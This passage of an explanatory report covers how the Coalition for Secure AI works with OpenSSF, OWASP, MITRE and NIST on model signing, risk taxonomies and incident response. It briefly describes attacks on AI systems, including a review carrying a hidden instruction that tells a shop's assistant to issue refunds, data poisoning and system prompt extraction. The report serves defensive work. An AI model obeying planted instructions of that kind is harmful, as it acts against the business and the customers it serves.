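# How the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works with other AI security and standards bodies

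## What CoSAI is and which bodies were already at work (to July 2024)

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes free guidance and software for protecting AI systems against attack. Fourteen companies launched it on 18 July 2024 under OASIS Open, an international consortium that develops technical standards. They wanted developers to be able to secure AI systems without having to work through what CoSAI's *OP Charter* calls "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed". They thought that even very experienced organisations struggled to assess the risks.

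Writing new guidelines to fix a patchwork of existing ones risks adding to the patchwork. A developer who already has to reconcile three lists of AI risks gains little from a fourth unless its writers have consulted those who wrote the others. CoSAI's founders therefore promised in the charter to work with other organisations "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". How much that promise could achieve depended on CoSAI's own rules and on the work other bodies were already doing.

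### Sponsors, committee and contributors

Sponsors fund CoSAI, and each has one vote on the Project Governing Board, whatever it pays. The board sets strategy and approves official publications. In its launch announcement, OASIS (2024) listed Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as founding Premier sponsors, the highest tier, and Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz as other founding sponsors. As of August 2026, CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues of $70,000 for a Premier sponsor, $2,600 to $31,500 for a general sponsor depending on its headcount, and $1,300 for a university or a nonprofit trade association.

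Funding matters more for seats on the Technical Steering Committee, which directs the technical work. Under governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted a month after the launch and revised in October 2025, every Premier or founding sponsor may appoint an expert. The board can also appoint outsiders, at most one for each working group and at least two in all. CoSAI intends these seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies. The committee must choose its one voter on the board from among the outsiders, so that no company has two votes there. If the board agrees by consensus, another security organisation can therefore take part in CoSAI's technical decisions without paying dues, as OWASP later did.

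CoSAI's steering committee formed in October 2024 with co-chairs from IBM and Anthropic, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024). It oversees CoSAI's working groups, called workstreams. The three founding workstreams cover software supply chains for AI, help for defenders against AI-assisted attacks, and risk governance. CoSAI later added a fourth on agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. Anyone who signs a licence agreement may write for a workstream, and its leaders need not work for a sponsor.

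When the contributors to a workstream agree on a text, the committee and the board have five days to review it. The committee then votes, and the board calls for consensus over another three to five days. OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) do not allow the board to delegate this final decision, so only the board can issue a CoSAI paper, even if an expert from OWASP or MITRE drafted all of it.

### Why a CoSAI paper is usually not a standard

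Most of what CoSAI publishes under the OASIS name is guidance, although OASIS is a standards body. Under the OASIS rules, the board can approve any product of the project's public repositories as a "release" after giving contributors fourteen days' notice, but a release does not have the status of a standard. The copyright notice in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes the paper as a "Non-Standards Track Work Product" and states that the patent provisions of OASIS's intellectual property policy do not apply to it.

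The rules do offer a way up, which OASIS explains in its handbook for open projects:

1. The board approves the text as a draft specification, again after fourteen days' notice.
2. OASIS checks the text against its template, and the board adopts it as a Project Specification by a special majority.
3. At least three organisations state that they have used the specification successfully.
4. The board votes again to make it a candidate standard, and the public has 60 days to comment.
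5. If OASIS members then raise no objection, it becomes an OASIS Standard.

The board cannot send the text to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or a similar authority until that point. OASIS also requires that the authority's version not differ materially from its own.

The third step probably explains why most CoSAI papers stop at a release. Organisations that vouch for a specification declare that they have met some or all of its conformance clauses, and a paper of advice has none. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which the board approved in January 2026, covers a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. It is presented as guidance and leaves implementation to later CoSAI papers. A developer who prefers OWASP's advice on the same subject can follow it without breaking any standard, so CoSAI's papers compete with those of other bodies on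 usefulness alone.

### What falls inside the scope

CoSAI deals with attacks on AI systems. The examples in its charter include model theft, data poisoning (adding harmful examples to the data a model learns from) and prompt injection (putting malicious instructions in the text a model reads). They also include attempts to extract confidential information from training data or to work out whether a particular person's record was in it.

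The founders excluded misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, and the use of AI to generate malware or phishing messages from CoSAI's scope. CoSAI deals with attacks on AI systems rather than harmful output from them. Its scope therefore covers an attacker who plants text on a web page to make a company's assistant leak customer records, but not a criminal who asks the same assistant to write a phishing email. The 2026 paper on signing adds ethics, fairness, explainability, safety and consumer privacy to the exclusions. Excluding consumer privacy is a retreat from the charter, which called the third workstream "AI Security and Privacy Governance". CoSAI has since dropped "Privacy" from that title.

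The scope is the part of CoSAI's charter that gives other bodies the firmest assurance, because OASIS rules let the board put only work within that scope on the standards track. The board may later clarify or narrow the scope but never widen it. CoSAI therefore could not turn a text on hate speech or bias into an OASIS Standard, even if its sponsors wanted to. The scope gives no such protection to the several organisations that were working on prompt injection or data poisoning by July 2024.

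### The bodies already in the field

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community founded in 2001 (until 2023 the W stood for "Web"). In August 2023 its volunteers published the first full version of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the leading security risks in software built on large language models. The team then widened its work, and by 2025 it had become the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which is run by a board. The project's *Project Governance* sets staggered two-year terms for board members. The OWASP AI Exchange is a separate project that Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, started in 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy. It took its present name in 2023. Its contributors collect threats and controls and feed them into formal standards.

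MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has its own identifier. MITRE, Microsoft and other partners released the first version in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE renamed it ATLAS in 2021.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sets out a process for identifying, measuring and acting on AI risks, and for deciding who is responsible for them.

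The Linux Foundation set up the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in August 2020. According to OpenSSF's *Organizational Structure Overview*, a Governing Board handles budget and legal matters, while a Technical Advisory Council is responsible for the technical projects. The projects produce software and specifications for open-source developers, including SLSA, a scheme for recording how a piece of software was built. In June 2025 OpenSSF (2025) added a format for signing AI models, so that users can check who published a model and whether anyone has altered it.

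Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The member companies fund it and use it to exchange information and publish reports on managing the risks of the most capable models. All six companies except Meta were also founding sponsors of CoSAI, and CoSAI's *Leadership Team* now lists Meta as a Premier sponsor.

Governments had begun to test models themselves. In November 2023, the United Kingdom created its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced a counterpart within NIST. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks.

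| Body | Kind of product | What a user gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | List of leading risks (Top 10) | Priorities for a development team |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques | Codes for describing and tracking attacks |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary management process | A method for assigning and reviewing responsibility |
| OpenSSF | Software and specifications | Tools to build into a product |
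| Frontier Model Forum | Forum of model developers | Shared practice, mainly among its members |
| AI security institutes | Government testing | Findings about particular models |

Two bodies can cover the same attack without duplicating each other. OWASP lists prompt injection as a risk to prioritize, while ATLAS catalogs it as a technique with a code, and a security team may want both. CoSAI's problem was that its planned products resembled the work of several bodies at once. Its governance workstream was to write a taxonomy of risks and controls, which OWASP and MITRE had already partly done, and a checklist and scorecard for managing risk, which were close to NIST's work. Its supply chain workstream set out to extend SLSA, an OpenSSF scheme, to AI models.

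### What the founders promised

In the sixth section of the charter, the founders wrote that CoSAI would align and collaborate "wherever possible" with organisations such as OpenSSF, the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance, Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. The Cloud Security Alliance began with guidance for cloud computing, and Partnership on AI has brought companies, academics and civil society groups together since 2016. The founders expected "topic-specific engagements" and left each working group to arrange its own.

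OWASP, MITRE and NIST are missing from the list. The words "such as" make it a list of examples, so the founders did not rule these three out, but the omissions are still surprising. OWASP's 2023 list already included prompt injection, training data poisoning and model theft, which the charter gives as examples of risks in scope.

Two founding companies described the partnerships differently on their own blogs. Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that CoSAI would collaborate with the Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI, OpenSSF and MLCommons, a consortium best known for AI benchmarks. They left out the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance. They also wrote that the supply chain workstream would build on NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, but they did not name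 NIST as a partner.

Cisco's launch post lists the same four future partners as Google's, but adds that CoSAI "collaborates with NIST", OpenSSF and others through research, shared practice and joint open-source projects. CoSAI launched that day, so this can hardly describe a record of joint work, and neither the charter nor the OASIS announcement mentions an arrangement with NIST. Only OpenSSF, Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum appear in the charter and both companies' posts, while OWASP and MITRE appear in none of the three.

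In the OASIS announcement, board co-chair Omar Santos of Cisco went further than the charter, saying that the goal was "to eliminate redundancy". The founders had done little groundwork for this. OASIS asks in its handbook that a project's proposers list all related projects and describe how their own approach differs from or complements each one, but CoSAI's founders listed only five names, with no comparison. The section also lies outside the scope that binds the standards track, and the board can rewrite it by an ordinary full majority, so keeping the promise depends on the sponsors' goodwill and the effort put into the workstreams.

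Under the same section, members may donate their own frameworks to CoSAI, which could create new overlap from inside the coalition. Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework in September 2025. According to OASIS's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), the data included a map of AI security risks. By August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation (2026) was offering a matrix of AI controls and a certification for organisations, both close to the taxonomy and scorecard in CoSAI's plans.

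To keep the promise, both sides would first have to agree on a statement of which body handles which subject. Shared seats would also help if they came with a vote or a role in drafting. One person holding roles in both bodies is a weaker link. Vincent Danen of Red Hat, for instance, sits on the governing boards of both CoSAI and OpenSSF, so he can pass news between them, but his position commits neither to anything. Publishing a single specification together would bind two bodies more tightly, because they could not then contradict each other on its subject. If they kept separate documents, common terms would at least let developers match entries in one framework to those in another. In 2026, CoSAI, NIST and both OWASP projects were among the bodies that formed a group called MOSAIC to make their guidance more consistent. The supply chain workstream needed some such arrangement from the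 start, because its plan to use cryptography to prove where AI models came from overlapped with OpenSSF's work.

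## How CoSAI and OpenSSF divided the work on signing AI models (2024–2025)

OpenSSF was already building a tool for signing AI models when CoSAI launched. CoSAI's supply chain workstream could easily have built a second, but CoSAI left the software and file format to OpenSSF and wrote advice on what to sign, when to sign it and what to do with the signatures. Most of the people who arranged this split had roles in both organizations.

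### The plan in September 2024

Two months after the launch, OpenSSF's general manager, Omkhar Arasaratnam, interviewed David LaBianca, Mihai Maruseac and Jay White on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024). LaBianca, a security engineering director at Google, sat on CoSAI's governing board. Maruseac, also of Google, and White, of Microsoft, co-led OpenSSF's working group on AI and machine learning security. White also sat on CoSAI's board.

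Arasaratnam asked why the field needed another forum. LaBianca answered that OpenSSF, OWASP, the Frontier Model Forum and the Cloud Security Alliance were doing good work in specific domains, but that nobody was telling a chief technology officer how to combine their work ("Where's the glue?"). CoSAI meant to fill that gap.

The plan for AI supply chains was more specific. OpenSSF was working on provenance statements, which record a model's inputs and the steps that produced it. LaBianca wanted CoSAI to work out what else practitioners would want in these statements, such as the regions where the developer was allowed to use the training data. OpenSSF and CoSAI would then decide together whether to include it. Maruseac said OpenSSF had found that hashing a large model as one block took far too long, and was testing faster methods that would work for both signatures and provenance.

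LaBianca also said that CoSAI's interest in supply chains began in conversations with Maruseac, others at Google, and White, so the people best placed to object to a rival project had helped plan the workstream. LaBianca acknowledged that teams might still "bump heads" but expected the overlap in membership to keep such disputes useful. No one on the podcast mentioned a written agreement, and OpenSSF described the partnership as "potential" in its episode summary.

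### From a library to a recommendation

Work on signing models began before CoSAI existed. By October 2023, Google (2023) was promoting model signatures made with Sigstore, a free set of software-signing tools that is now an OpenSSF project. Google was also asking model hubs, the websites where developers share models, to put a badge on signed models.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing library on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the release announcement, describes plans to sign datasets next and then other metadata, "as proposed under the Coalition for Secure AI". Google divided the work the same way in its own post on the release. It directed readers interested in the software to OpenSSF's meetings, and those who wanted to shape what came next to CoSAI, where Google and its partners were starting a group on signed records such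 as model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits) and evaluation results.

In June 2025 OpenSSF turned the library's signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other software could write and read the same signatures. The format has an optional section for extra information about the model, but the library did not yet support that section. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues wrote in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the OpenSSF group was "engaging with" CoSAI on what to record, including training data sources, hardware and compliance details.

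CoSAI's board approved *Signing ML Artifacts* on 29 September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it seven weeks later. The paper recommends OMS instead of defining its own format. It gives reasons against several alternatives: SPDX, a standard format for listing software components, has more features than signing needs; PKCS#7, an older signature format, produces large signatures and slows the process; and Amazon's signing service ties users to Amazon. These reasons are sensible, but CoSAI offers no measurements to support them.

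### Signing and checking a three-file model

Ordinary software signing suits models poorly because a model is usually a collection of files, some of them very large. If the publisher signed each file separately, a user would have to fetch and check every signature, and could end up with files from different versions. OMS covers the whole collection with one signature:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of fixed length that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the file. The software can split a very large file and hash the parts in parallel.
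2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It wraps the manifest and signature together with the material needed to check them, such as a certificate. The result is a separate small file, so the model itself does not change.
5. The user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

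Suppose a company publishes a model made of a settings file, a tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) and a weights file (the numbers the model learned in training). An attacker breaks into the hub that hosts the model and alters the weights. The table shows each hash as four invented characters, though a real hash in the common SHA-256 format has 64.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
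|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
| Tokenizer | b71c | b71c | Match |
| Weights | 08de | e452 | No match |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because the attacker did not change the manifest. Verification fails at the comparison, and the user learns which file is wrong. If the attacker changed "08de" to "e452" in the manifest, the signature would fail because it covers the manifest's exact contents. The attacker could sign a new manifest with their own key, but the valid signature would be under the wrong name, so the user has to know whose signature to expect.

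An attacker who stole the company's private key could get past all of these checks. Sigstore makes that harder by issuing a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login, which leaves no permanent key to steal. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the user's software also confirms that the signature appears in a public log. A publisher that watches the log can spot signatures someone else made in its name. OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, which suits companies that already manage their own but leaves them with the risk that a key is stolen.

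### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves only that the files are the ones a particular publisher signed. The hashes will match even if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data or built in a backdoor. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test for these separately.

An insider could also change the weights after training but before the publisher signs them, so CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and again on release. Even an early signature depends on a secure training system, as Google acknowledged in its post on the library.

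The CoSAI paper goes too far in saying that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". Nothing in the method supports this, and a signature on a harmful model would help an injured customer show where the model came from.

### What CoSAI added

CoSAI's main contribution was to set out what a publisher might want to sign besides the files. The paper distinguishes three kinds of claim, each tied to the identity of whoever makes it:

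- **Integrity:** the model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** a particular process produced the model from particular inputs.
- **Properties:** the model has some other stated characteristic, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

Software publishers already make the first two kinds of claim. CoSAI added claims about a model's properties because inspecting the model's files reveals little about how it behaves. When a company signs a benchmark score, the signature stops anyone else from altering the score and stops the company from denying that it made the claim. The signature does not make the score true, so a buyer still decides whether to trust the company, and can stop trusting it if the score turns out to be false.

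The paper also describes three maturity levels, so that an organisation can start simply. At the basic level, the organisation signs its own models and checks the signatures on models it receives. At the middle level, signatures form a chain. If a bank adapts a signed open model to its own documents and then compresses it, each version gets a signature that refers to the previous one. If someone later finds that the original was trained on poisoned data, the bank can tell that its own model descends from it. At the top level, the bank's systems apply automatic rules to signed claims about training and testing, and could refuse any model without an approved source of training data.

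These levels fit the plan from the podcast, in which OpenSSF would supply the mechanism and CoSAI the reasons to use it. But the software covered mainly the basic level. When CoSAI approved the paper, OpenSSF was still "aiming to offer" signed provenance in later releases of its library. An organisation that wanted to reach the upper levels would have to build or find much of the tooling itself.

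CoSAI planned to take the subject further in an Artifact Integrity Maturity Model. Its second-year review listed the model as a forthcoming publication, with a subtitle about trust and provenance across the AI supply chain (CoSAI, 2026). Judging by its title, the model appears to expand on the three levels.

### Who uses the format

NVIDIA is the largest known user. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Customers can download a model with its signature, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate and check all three with OpenSSF's tool. CoSAI presents NVIDIA as a case study, but NVIDIA began signing before OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the library and six months before CoSAI approved its paper. The OpenSSF project, which NVIDIA helped to lead, deserves the credit for this adoption.

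Other uses are more tentative. HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped write OMS, described Google's model hub Kaggle as "actively adopting" the format, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes only a prototype, which automatically signed models as their authors uploaded them, using each author's Kaggle identity. IBM signs models in its Granite family, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of changes that could break it. Red Hat distributes its own build of the library as a "Tech Preview", according to its *rh-model-signing*.

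NVIDIA, Google, IBM and Red Hat contributed to OMS, and NVIDIA, Google and IBM are also Premier sponsors of CoSAI. Their use of the format shows that it works in practice, but it is weaker evidence that CoSAI has persuaded anyone who was not already involved to follow its recommendation.

### Shared staff and no written agreement

The same four people wrote both of OpenSSF's 2025 announcements, and three of them are also credited in CoSAI's paper. The fourth, Daniel Major of NVIDIA, is not, but another NVIDIA employee, Daniel Rohrer, was one of the paper's editors. White helped lead the responsible group in each body but did not write the announcements.

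| Person | Employer | Role at OpenSSF | Role at CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihai Maruseac | Google | Chairs the AI working group and the signing project | Editor of the signing paper |
| Jay White | Microsoft | Co-chairs the AI working group | Co-leads the supply chain workstream |
| Martin Sablotny | NVIDIA | Co-leads the signing project | Contributor to the signing paper |
| Eoin Wickens | HiddenLayer | Co-leads the signing project | Contributor to the signing paper |

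White described the meeting schedule on OpenSSF's *What’s in the SOSS?* (2025). The OpenSSF group met every other Monday. CoSAI's supply chain workstream met every other Wednesday, and in the weeks between, White attended CoSAI's meetings on model signing and model cards. White attended all of these meetings, so neither body could start a competing format without the other hearing of it. Maruseac (2025) also treated the work as a single programme, promising in the summary of a conference talk to present what "we are planning to work on under OpenSSF and CoSAI".

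This overlap prevented duplication, but it also means that CoSAI's recommendation was not independent. Maruseac led the project that produced OMS, then helped edit the paper in which CoSAI recommended OMS over its rivals. The paper's credits list his employer but not his position at OpenSSF. Some of the other editors and contributors came from companies with less at stake in the format, including Thomson Reuters and Dell, and may have tested the argument. The comparison is still best read as the developers' case for their own design.

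Neither the announcements nor the CoSAI paper mentions a written agreement between the two bodies. CoSAI gave seats on its Technical Steering Committee to OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance, but not to OpenSSF, although CoSAI's charter had named it as a future partner. CoSAI as a body therefore has no vote on changes to the format it recommends, and OpenSSF has no vote on CoSAI's advice.

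The arrangement probably depends more on the employers' interests than on Maruseac and White, because those interests would remain if either of them changed jobs. Google had invested in Sigstore signatures before CoSAI existed, and NVIDIA was already shipping signed models, so a rival CoSAI format would have created extra work for two of CoSAI's Premier sponsors.

They give less protection to the unfinished part of the plan, in which CoSAI was to help decide what model information an OMS signature should include. Red Hat's documentation still describes adding model card information as an idea for the future. The two bodies must agree on details to do that work, and a company can sign its models without it. The two bodies had no formal link until late 2026, when OpenSSF (2026) announced that it had joined MOSAIC, the coordination group that CoSAI had helped form that April.

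## OWASP's seat at CoSAI and the links to OWASP, MITRE and NIST frameworks (2025–2026)

CoSAI coordinated with OpenSSF through people who held roles in both, but tried a more formal arrangement with OWASP. In March 2025 its governing board voted unanimously to offer OWASP a seat on the Technical Steering Committee, the first for an organisation that was not a sponsor. Later that year, CoSAI linked its own catalogue of AI risks to frameworks from OWASP, MITRE and NIST. Those bodies did not endorse the links, some of which are wrong.

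### OWASP joins the steering committee

Van der Veer (2025), who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, told OWASP's global board about the vote in an email of 21 March titled *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*. He proposed a call with CoSAI about who would represent OWASP, and suggested that Aruneesh Salhotra and Scott Clinton, a leader of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, join him. Both of OWASP's AI projects were therefore involved in the discussion.

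OWASP still had to complete its own checks, which Andrew van der Stock was handling. Three days later, he asked Clinton for the partnership programme's memorandum of understanding. The email thread ends before anyone signs it.

In its second-year review, published around July 2026, CoSAI (2026) welcomed OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance to the committee. In 2024, the founders had named the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance as future partners, but not OWASP. CoSAI did not say when each organisation took its seat or who represents it.

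Under CoSAI's governance rules, committee members choose workstream leaders, work with the board on each workstream's roadmap, and vote on finished papers. The roadmap matters most for avoiding duplication, because OWASP can object to a proposed paper that would repeat its Top 10 for LLM Applications before anyone has written it. A member that misses two meetings in a row without notice loses its vote until it has attended two more, so OWASP has to attend regularly to keep its say.

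OWASP cannot block a paper alone, because a paper needs only a majority of the committee to go to the sponsors' governing board. The outside members share a single vote on that board, so if OWASP's representative held it, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance would have none. The rules also limit each legal entity to one voting seat on the committee, so OWASP's two AI projects have to share one. Under the rules, members should help with at least one workstream, but OWASP does not have to change its own publications.

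The AI Exchange has ambitions close to CoSAI's. In OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, its leaders aim to make it "the authoritative source for consensus, alignment, and collaboration" among AI initiatives. They restrict it to threats against AI systems, much as CoSAI's founders did. Their plans also cover several subjects on which CoSAI has since published:

| Subject in the AI Exchange's charter | CoSAI's publication |
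|---|---|
| Common taxonomy of threats and controls | Risk Map (September 2025) |
| Supply chain guidance | *Signing ML Artifacts* (September 2025) |
| Incident response plan | AI Incident Response Framework (October 2025) |
| Shared responsibility model | AI Shared Responsibility Framework (May 2026) |

CoSAI released all four after inviting OWASP to join the committee. The AI Exchange is meant to be one coherent publication, whereas CoSAI issues separate papers and tools. OWASP lets anyone copy the AI Exchange's text without credit, so CoSAI could reuse it. But the AI Exchange's leaders list MITRE ATLAS, NIST and OWASP's Top 10 as targets for further alignment, and don't include CoSAI.

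### From Google's map to CoSAI's

CoSAI criticised the NIST, OWASP and MITRE frameworks before it linked its own work to them. In *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025), which the board approved in July, CoSAI credited NIST with the strongest foundation for managing AI risk but found that its advice gave little detail on implementation. It praised OWASP's Top 10 as practical but objected that the list covered only language models. It also complained that MITRE's ATLAS catalogued attacks without the countermeasures a defender needs. The criticism of ATLAS was too harsh, since ATLAS does contain mitigations with their own codes, and CoSAI provided for those codes in its mapping four months later.

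CoSAI concluded that the field needed "framework convergence, not proliferation" and that organisations lacked "translation layers" between the existing frameworks. The criticism would have been more convincing if the frameworks' maintainers had helped test it, but the paper's credits identify nobody from NIST, MITRE or OWASP. They list staff from companies including Cisco, Trend Micro, Amazon and Google.

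CoSAI built its own translation layer, the Risk Map, on the Secure AI Framework data whose donation by Google OASIS had announced on 16 September 2025. CoSAI divides the map into four parts:

- **Components** are the pieces of an AI system, grouped into data, infrastructure, model and application.
- **Risks** are the threats to those pieces, such as data poisoning.
- **Controls** are the measures that reduce the risks.
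- **Personas** are seven roles, such as model provider or application developer. They show who is responsible for a control and whom a risk affects.

A developer building a customer service assistant can look up their persona in the map, find the risks that apply to it and see which controls address them. The map also gives each risk one name. Security teams had been calling much the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking or jailbreaking, which made reports hard to compare. CoSAI publishes the map as structured data, so companies can load it into their own software.

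On 5 November 2025 a CoSAI working group finished linking 15 risks and 8 controls to four outside frameworks. These were MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI RMF, the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, and STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for sorting security threats into six kinds (CoSAI, 2025). The group read each framework and judged which entries matched CoSAI's descriptions. Google Cloud also counts 15 risks in Google's framework, so the group probably used Google's original set.

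### Two attacks in four frameworks

Prompt injection and data poisoning show how the mapping works:

| | Prompt injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051 | AML.T0020, AML.T0019, AML.T0010.002 |
| OWASP Top 10 | LLM01 | LLM04 |
| STRIDE | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Stage | Running system | Data preparation, training, maintenance |
| Access the attacker needs | None, or that of an ordinary user | A place in the supply chain, or privileged access |

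Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads customer reviews, and someone hides an instruction in a review telling it to issue refunds. A security analyst records the attack under MITRE's code AML.T0051, while the shop's developers file the weakness under OWASP's LLM01. CoSAI links both codes to one risk, so the analyst and the developers can tell they are working on the same problem.

MITRE gives data poisoning three ATLAS codes because it distinguishes how bad data can reach a model. An attacker might tamper with the training data, publish a poisoned dataset for others to download, or compromise a data supplier. OWASP puts all three under LLM04, so a company that keeps only the developers' OWASP code loses the analyst's record of how the bad data got in.

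The mapping works less well in reverse, because CoSAI also links LLM01, OWASP's entry on prompt injection, to model evasion. In model evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a model misjudges it, as when malware gets past an AI detector. This attack has its own ATLAS codes, AML.T0015 and AML.T0043, so a developer who starts from LLM01 could find three ATLAS codes, two of which are for model evasion.

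LLM04 has a similar problem, because CoSAI links it to unauthorised training data as well as to poisoning. Training a model on customer records without permission may be illegal, but it doesn't involve poisoning the records. CoSAI acknowledges that some of its matches are approximate, and it considered adding confidence scores, which would help users tell close matches from loose ones.

### What the mapping leaves out

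Three of OWASP's ten entries have no direct match among CoSAI's risks: LLM07 (system prompt leakage), LLM08 (vector and embedding weaknesses) and LLM09 (misinformation). The lack of a match for LLM09 was to be expected because misinformation is outside CoSAI's scope, but the other two are security problems that CoSAI had already written about.

System prompt leakage occurs when an attacker gets a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. CoSAI's July 2025 paper cited one such case, in which researchers extracted the instructions from Microsoft's Bing Chat, as an example of the new attacks on AI. The working group found that this entry only partly overlaps with the Risk Map.

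LLM08 concerns the databases that many AI systems use to store documents as lists of numbers and retrieve passages relevant to a question. An attacker who plants a document there can influence the answers. In October 2025, CoSAI expanded the map's coverage of AI agents to include retrieved content as a component, but the working group noted in November that LLM08 was "not yet represented" among the risks. CoSAI's defenders workstream had meanwhile written response procedures for such attacks.

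CoSAI's table of main links also includes two risks with no matching OWASP entry, model exfiltration and model reverse engineering, which both concern model theft. OWASP gave model theft its own entry in its 2023 list but not in its 2025 list. A company that relied only on the 2025 list could give model theft too little attention, so the Risk Map is a useful supplement.

Several of CoSAI's risks have no matching technique in MITRE's ATLAS because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and these risks can arise without an attacker. One is excessive data handling, such as a hospital keeping patients' conversations with a chatbot for longer than its policy allows. CoSAI was right to leave the ATLAS field empty for these risks, because forcing a match would have made the mapping less accurate.

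CoSAI linked the NIST AI RMF only to controls, because the framework describes what an organisation should do about risk. A user who starts from the risk of data poisoning must first find the control for cleaning training data, which is linked to the NIST codes MS-2.7 and MS-2.8. CoSAI found NIST's categories too broad for many technical controls, so an engineer may learn little about what to build from even a correct link.

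### Errors that a shared review could have caught

CoSAI's key to the NIST codes wrongly expands MS as "Manage" and M as "Measure". NIST uses MS for Measure and MG for Manage. The numbering confirms the mistake, since the second category of NIST's Manage function stops at 2.4, while Measure 2.7 covers the evaluation of an AI system's security and resilience.

The wrong label alone would do little harm, because a reader who looks up MS-2.7 in NIST's documents will still find the right entry. But at least one link is also wrong in substance. CoSAI links its control for managing access to applications to MS-2.11 and gives "access controls and authentication" as part of its reason, but NIST's Measure 2.11 is about fairness and bias. A bank that copied this link into its audit records would be citing its access controls as evidence that its model is fair to customers.

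Someone at NIST would probably have spotted this quickly. But CoSAI says the maintainers of the other frameworks have neither endorsed nor validated its mappings, and it listed asking them for feedback as future work. OWASP had been invited to join the steering committee more than seven months earlier. The seat gave CoSAI an obvious way to ask OWASP to check at least the Top 10 links, but CoSAI recorded no such review. The mapping is therefore CoSAI's own interpretation of the other frameworks, and users should check a link before relying on it for compliance.

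The links also need updating, because MITRE, NIST and OWASP revise their frameworks independently. In June 2026, CoSAI's explanation of the mapping was still the first version, from November 2025. By then, CoSAI's *Frameworks*, the list of outside sources that the map supports, had grown to include the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The ATLAS version on the list was still 5.0.1, from October 2025.

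MITRE has since updated *ATLAS* (2020), and version 2026.07 includes entries it revised in May 2026. Many of these entries keep their 2021 codes, so most of CoSAI's links may well still lead to the right place. The greater risk is that CoSAI's map will miss newer techniques, particularly those used against AI agents, an area where CoSAI had already described ATLAS as still developing.

### ATLAS in the incident response framework

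CoSAI made heavier use of ATLAS in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*. The board approved this guide to handling attacks on AI systems on 27 October 2025. The defenders workstream based it on NIST's lifecycle for responding to security incidents and added guidance specific to AI. For example, at the recovery stage a company might have to retrain a model on data it trusts and test it again before returning it to service. A security team that already follows NIST can add these steps to its existing plan, which is the kind of reuse CoSAI's founders had promised.

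The workstream tells companies to use ATLAS when they assess risks and when they plan exercises in which staff play the attackers. It also encourages them to submit what they learn from real incidents to MITRE. Those submissions would help MITRE, which builds the ATLAS catalogue partly from observed attacks.

The guide goes on to list the ATLAS techniques that supposedly apply to each component of five common AI system designs, from a basic language model to an agent that retrieves documents. In CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, a post introducing the guide, these tables are one of the selling points. But the codes in them do not belong to ATLAS:

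| Attack or tactic | Code in the incident guide | Code in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AT1070 | AML.T0051 |
| Data poisoning | AT1050 | AML.T0020 |
| Reconnaissance | TA1002 | AML.TA0002 |
| Initial access | TA1008 | AML.TA0004 |
| Execution | TA1007 | AML.TA0005 |

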